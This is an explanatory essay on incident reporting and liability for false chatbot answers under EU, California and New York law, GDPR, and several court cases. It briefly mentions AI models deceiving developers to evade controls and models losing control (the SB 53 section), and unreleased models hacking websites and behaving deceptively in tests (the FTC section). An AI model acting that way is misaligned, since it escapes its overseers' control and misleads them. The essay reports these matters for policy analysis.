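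An incident is serious under the Act if it directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A week in the hospital would probably qualify as serious harm to health. The Act doesn't define an incident that isn't serious or require anyone to report one, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025).

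Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, allows 15 days to report serious harm to health and 10 to report a death.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the developer must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must also investigate and take corrective action, but its investigation may not alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities. The first report can be incomplete, so this need not delay a repair by much.

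Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It is less clear whether Article 73 has any effect yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the current dates. Article 73 was not postponed, so it formally began to apply in August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, it is hard to see which company would have to report. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by December 2027 will mostly be exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their makers substantially modify them.

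Even in 2028, Article 73 would probably not cover the overdose. A general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about medicine. EU law would probably treat a chatbot sold specifically for calculating doses as a medical device, and Article 73 leaves injuries from such devices to the medical device rules. Those rules already require makers to report serious incidents and, when they correct a dangerous fault, to bring a safety notice to users' attention. The 400 other people should therefore get a warning if the answer came from a dosing app, but the AI Act does not require one if it came from a general chatbot.

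Similar incidents can also go to different offices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the timetable, puts the AI Office in charge of systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. That would include ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews. If a firm other than OpenAI built a clinic's chatbot on OpenAI's model, a national authority would usually be in charge. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the EU's incident reports.

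California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, shows that it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

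- someone gains access to a model's internal parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in injury or death
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes injury or death
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The overdose fits none of these. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. If all 401 people took the wrong dose and were hospitalized, the developer would still not have to report it to California, because giving bad advice is not one of the listed kinds of conduct.

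New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses nearly the same definitions, so it would not cover the overdose either. Its main difference is a shorter reporting deadline. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or having good reason to believe it has. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. People who were harmed cannot sue under the act.

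| Law | Who reports | Deadline | In force | What the public sees | The overdose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025 | No duty to publish reports | Probably covered |
| EU, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for some large incidents | Formally since August 2026, in practice probably from December 2027 | No duty to publish reports | Not covered |
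| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Since January 2026 | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Not covered |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | From January 2027 | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 | Not covered |

Members of the public can also report incidents to California, but the state only has to review reports from developers. All of these reports are exempt from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), even the copies shared with legislators and the governor may be redacted to protect trade secrets.

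The reports would also contain little about the people affected. On California's form, a company gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York. Neither state's list includes how many people an incident affected or whether the company has warned them.

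### Correcting a statement about a person

None of these laws gives anyone a right to have a false answer corrected. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does, but only for information about an identifiable person. It requires organizations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. People can demand a correction, and the organization normally has a month to respond. The man who took the wrong dose has no such right, because a false statement about a medicine is not personal data.

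The two noyb complaints about ChatGPT tested these rules. One, over a public figure's wrong date of birth, went to the Austrian authority. OpenAI argued that it could not block the date without also blocking other information about him. noyb filed the other in Norway in 2025, over the false murder story about Holmen, and asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output, adjust the model and pay a fine. In noyb's view, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not excuse OpenAI from the duty to be accurate.

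The difficulty is partly technical. A bank can correct a birth date by changing one field in a database. A language model has no such field, because what it has learned is spread over billions of numbers, and the same numbers also help it answer unrelated questions. A developer has several imperfect options:

- **Retraining without the faulty source** is slow and expensive. It would probably not have helped Holmen, since ChatGPT had apparently invented the crime and mixed it with true details such as his home town.
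- **Further training to suppress the claim** can leave it available to someone who words the question differently, and can damage the model's knowledge of related subjects.
- **Blocking a name** works at once but is crude. ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal when he had in fact exposed a bribery scandal. In late 2024, users found that it stopped in mid-answer whenever it was about to write his name, which also affected everyone else called Brian Hood.
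- **Looking the person up**, which stopped the false story about Holmen, works only when the system searches and finds a reliable page.

Regulators also disagree about what the law requires of a model. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, so a person's rights apply to what a chatbot writes and not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded later that year that whether that is true depends on the model and on how easily someone could extract personal data from it. Hamburg's view would make compliance much easier, since a reliable filter on the output might be enough. A filter that always worked would also serve someone in Holmen's position nearly as well as a changed model. But filters miss rewordings, and a company that licenses the model may not use the same filter.

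Article 19 of the GDPR could help the people who were misled. It requires an organization that corrects or erases personal data to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If a stranger had asked ChatGPT about Holmen and received the murder story, that person would seem to be a recipient. OpenAI could then have to search its logs and write to them. It could reply that this is impossible if it has deleted the conversations, or disproportionate if it has to search millions of them. The second argument seems weak if the name is distinctive, because software can find it easily.

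### The Air Canada case

On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the discounts some airlines give people traveling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The answer also linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow the discount after travel.

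Moffatt paid more than C$1,600 for his flights and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused. After he sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised to update it. He turned down the airline's offer of a C$200 coupon and took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the first argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS. In his view, an airline is responsible for everything on its website, including a chatbot's answers, and customers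 should not have to check one part of the site against another.

In February 2024, Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This means that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave him false information, and caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on it. The award was C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees:

650.88 + 36.14 + 125 = C$812.02

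The decision came from a small claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. But the reasoning does not depend on the technology, and it would apply well to the invented bank's wrong deadline. A customer has good reason to trust a business about its own rules, and the business can easily check the answer.

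Unlike most misled people, Moffatt also had a screenshot, a loss he could prove and access to an inexpensive tribunal. His award did not help other travelers who had received the same advice. Some may have accepted the airline's refusal, and the decision did not require Air Canada to look for them.

### Defamation suits against AI companies

Someone falsely accused by a chatbot has a harder case, because the loss depends on what other people believed. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit about gun rights. ChatGPT's summary falsely described Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. Riehl soon found that this was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

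In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI for several independent reasons. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what Riehl already knew about the case. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and rejected his argument that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was itself negligent, because this would make OpenAI liable however careful it had been. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not recover punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

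This ruling favors AI companies, but the facts were unusually helpful to them because the only known reader did not believe the claim. A court could decide differently if an employer had read the claim and withdrawn a job offer. The ruling's reasoning about warnings is also debatable, because if a general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes were always enough, the company would never be liable for any particular mistake, even one that sounded entirely certain.

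Robby Starbuck, a US conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. He said he had told Meta about the error months earlier and that false statements had continued. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. The settlement set no precedent, but the dispute shows why warning a company matters, because once someone has reported a specific falsehood, the company can no longer argue that it did not know about it.

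Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 for at least $15 million over false claims that included sexual assault. Google responded that most of these concerned hallucinations by its earlier chatbot, Bard, and that it had addressed them in 2023. In the other main case, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state attorney general was suing it, and that customers canceled contracts as a result. At the end of 2025, neither court had decided whether Google was liable. Wolf River's case is the better test of whether courts will award compensation, because a canceled contract with a stated reason is much stronger evidence of harm than Walters had.

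### Paying for a physical injury

The man who took the wrong dose has a serious injury and a record of the chat, but it is uncertain whether he could win compensation. U.S. courts have long been reluctant to treat information as a defective product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on the guide and eating poisonous mushrooms. An AI company could argue that its chatbot is like the guide. The man could answer that a publisher passes on an author's work, whereas the company's own product generated the false answer specifically for him.

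A revised EU directive on product liability will make such claims easier, at least in principle. It covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market from December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume either point if the technology makes it too difficult to prove. But the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is information, like a sentence in an e-book, or evidence that the software is defective. The second reading seems better, because people use chatbots to produce such answers.

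Judges can already punish some people who pass on a chatbot's errors, such as lawyers who file invented citations. But those penalties fall on the user, who is the victim in the overdose case.

### What US regulators are asking for

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, could act without waiting for an injured person to sue. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas, sent on October 14, run to more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). The FTC is seeking documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and it plans to question executives. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

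The FTC's investigation follows incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it is probably not mainly about false answers to ordinary users. It could still be relevant to them, because the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers about a product. In an earlier inquiry, in 2023, the FTC asked OpenAI about complaints that ChatGPT had made false statements about people. On the day the FTC sent its new demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

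Regulators can also make a company contact its customers. In 2025 the FTC finalized an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The notice did not correct individual answers, but a future order could require corrections if the company still had its logs.

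The White House has relied more on voluntary promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

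The promised controls are meant to stop models from gaining access to computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor who checked only this could approve a company whose chatbot regularly gives wrong doses. Curi reports that in October the White House's AI task force announced an "industry-wide mandate" to notify and remediate incidents. The mandate was a response to Anthropic's use of government systems, so it probably isn't aimed at ordinary false answers either.

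### Whether more companies should have to report

The best argument for a wider reporting duty is that companies hold evidence nobody else can collect. Public databases miss most private errors, and securities filings usually describe AI risks only in general terms. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports. If several developers' chatbots gave the same wrong dose, each company might see only a few complaints, but an authority that received all of them could see the pattern and warn the public.

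The usual objection to mandatory incident reporting is the burden on companies. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules, it acknowledged that compliance had become harder than expected. The burden of reporting depends mainly on the threshold. Suppose a chatbot gives 1 billion answers a day, and 5% contain a major error. If the company had to report every error, it would file 50 million reports a day, too many to review. If it had to report only answers that contributed to serious harm, and one in 10 million did, it would file 100 a day, or 36,500 a year. That would be manageable, since US drug regulators receive about 2 million reports of side effects a year.

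A threshold based on serious harm is still vague. The AI Act includes harm that an incident "indirectly" causes, and a company may not know whether a user followed the chatbot's advice, a doctor's or both. A cautious company would report too much and a less cautious one too little, so their totals would depend more on how cautious they are than on how much harm their chatbots cause. State deadlines also differ. An incident that developers must report within 15 days in California will have to be reported within three in New York. California's law offers a partial solution by letting developers follow a federal standard instead, if the state decides it is at least as strict.

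Reporting could also make companies more secretive. The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that avoids looking for errors has less to report. Employees may also write less down if they expect a claimant's lawyer to read it. Keeping reports confidential, as California does, reduces this fear, which is a fair reason not to publish every report in full. But it also keeps the information from the people who received the false answer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

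A more useful duty would cover fewer subjects than the AI Act and include smaller incidents than SB 53. It could apply when a company has confirmed that an answer about medicine, legal deadlines, voting or money was false and knows that it reached more than, say, 100 people. Counting recipients is easier than testing for indirect harm, although the rule would need an exception for a single death or serious injury. The company would report how many people received the answer and how many of them it has told about the error. An authority could publish both numbers without naming any user or revealing how the model works.

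The developer in the overdose case would then have to report that 401 people had received the wrong dose. If it had warned none of them, the authority could order it to warn them. The law would also have to require companies to keep the relevant logs long enough. The AI Office can already order a company under its supervision to keep data needed for an investigation, but such an order may come after the data has been deleted.
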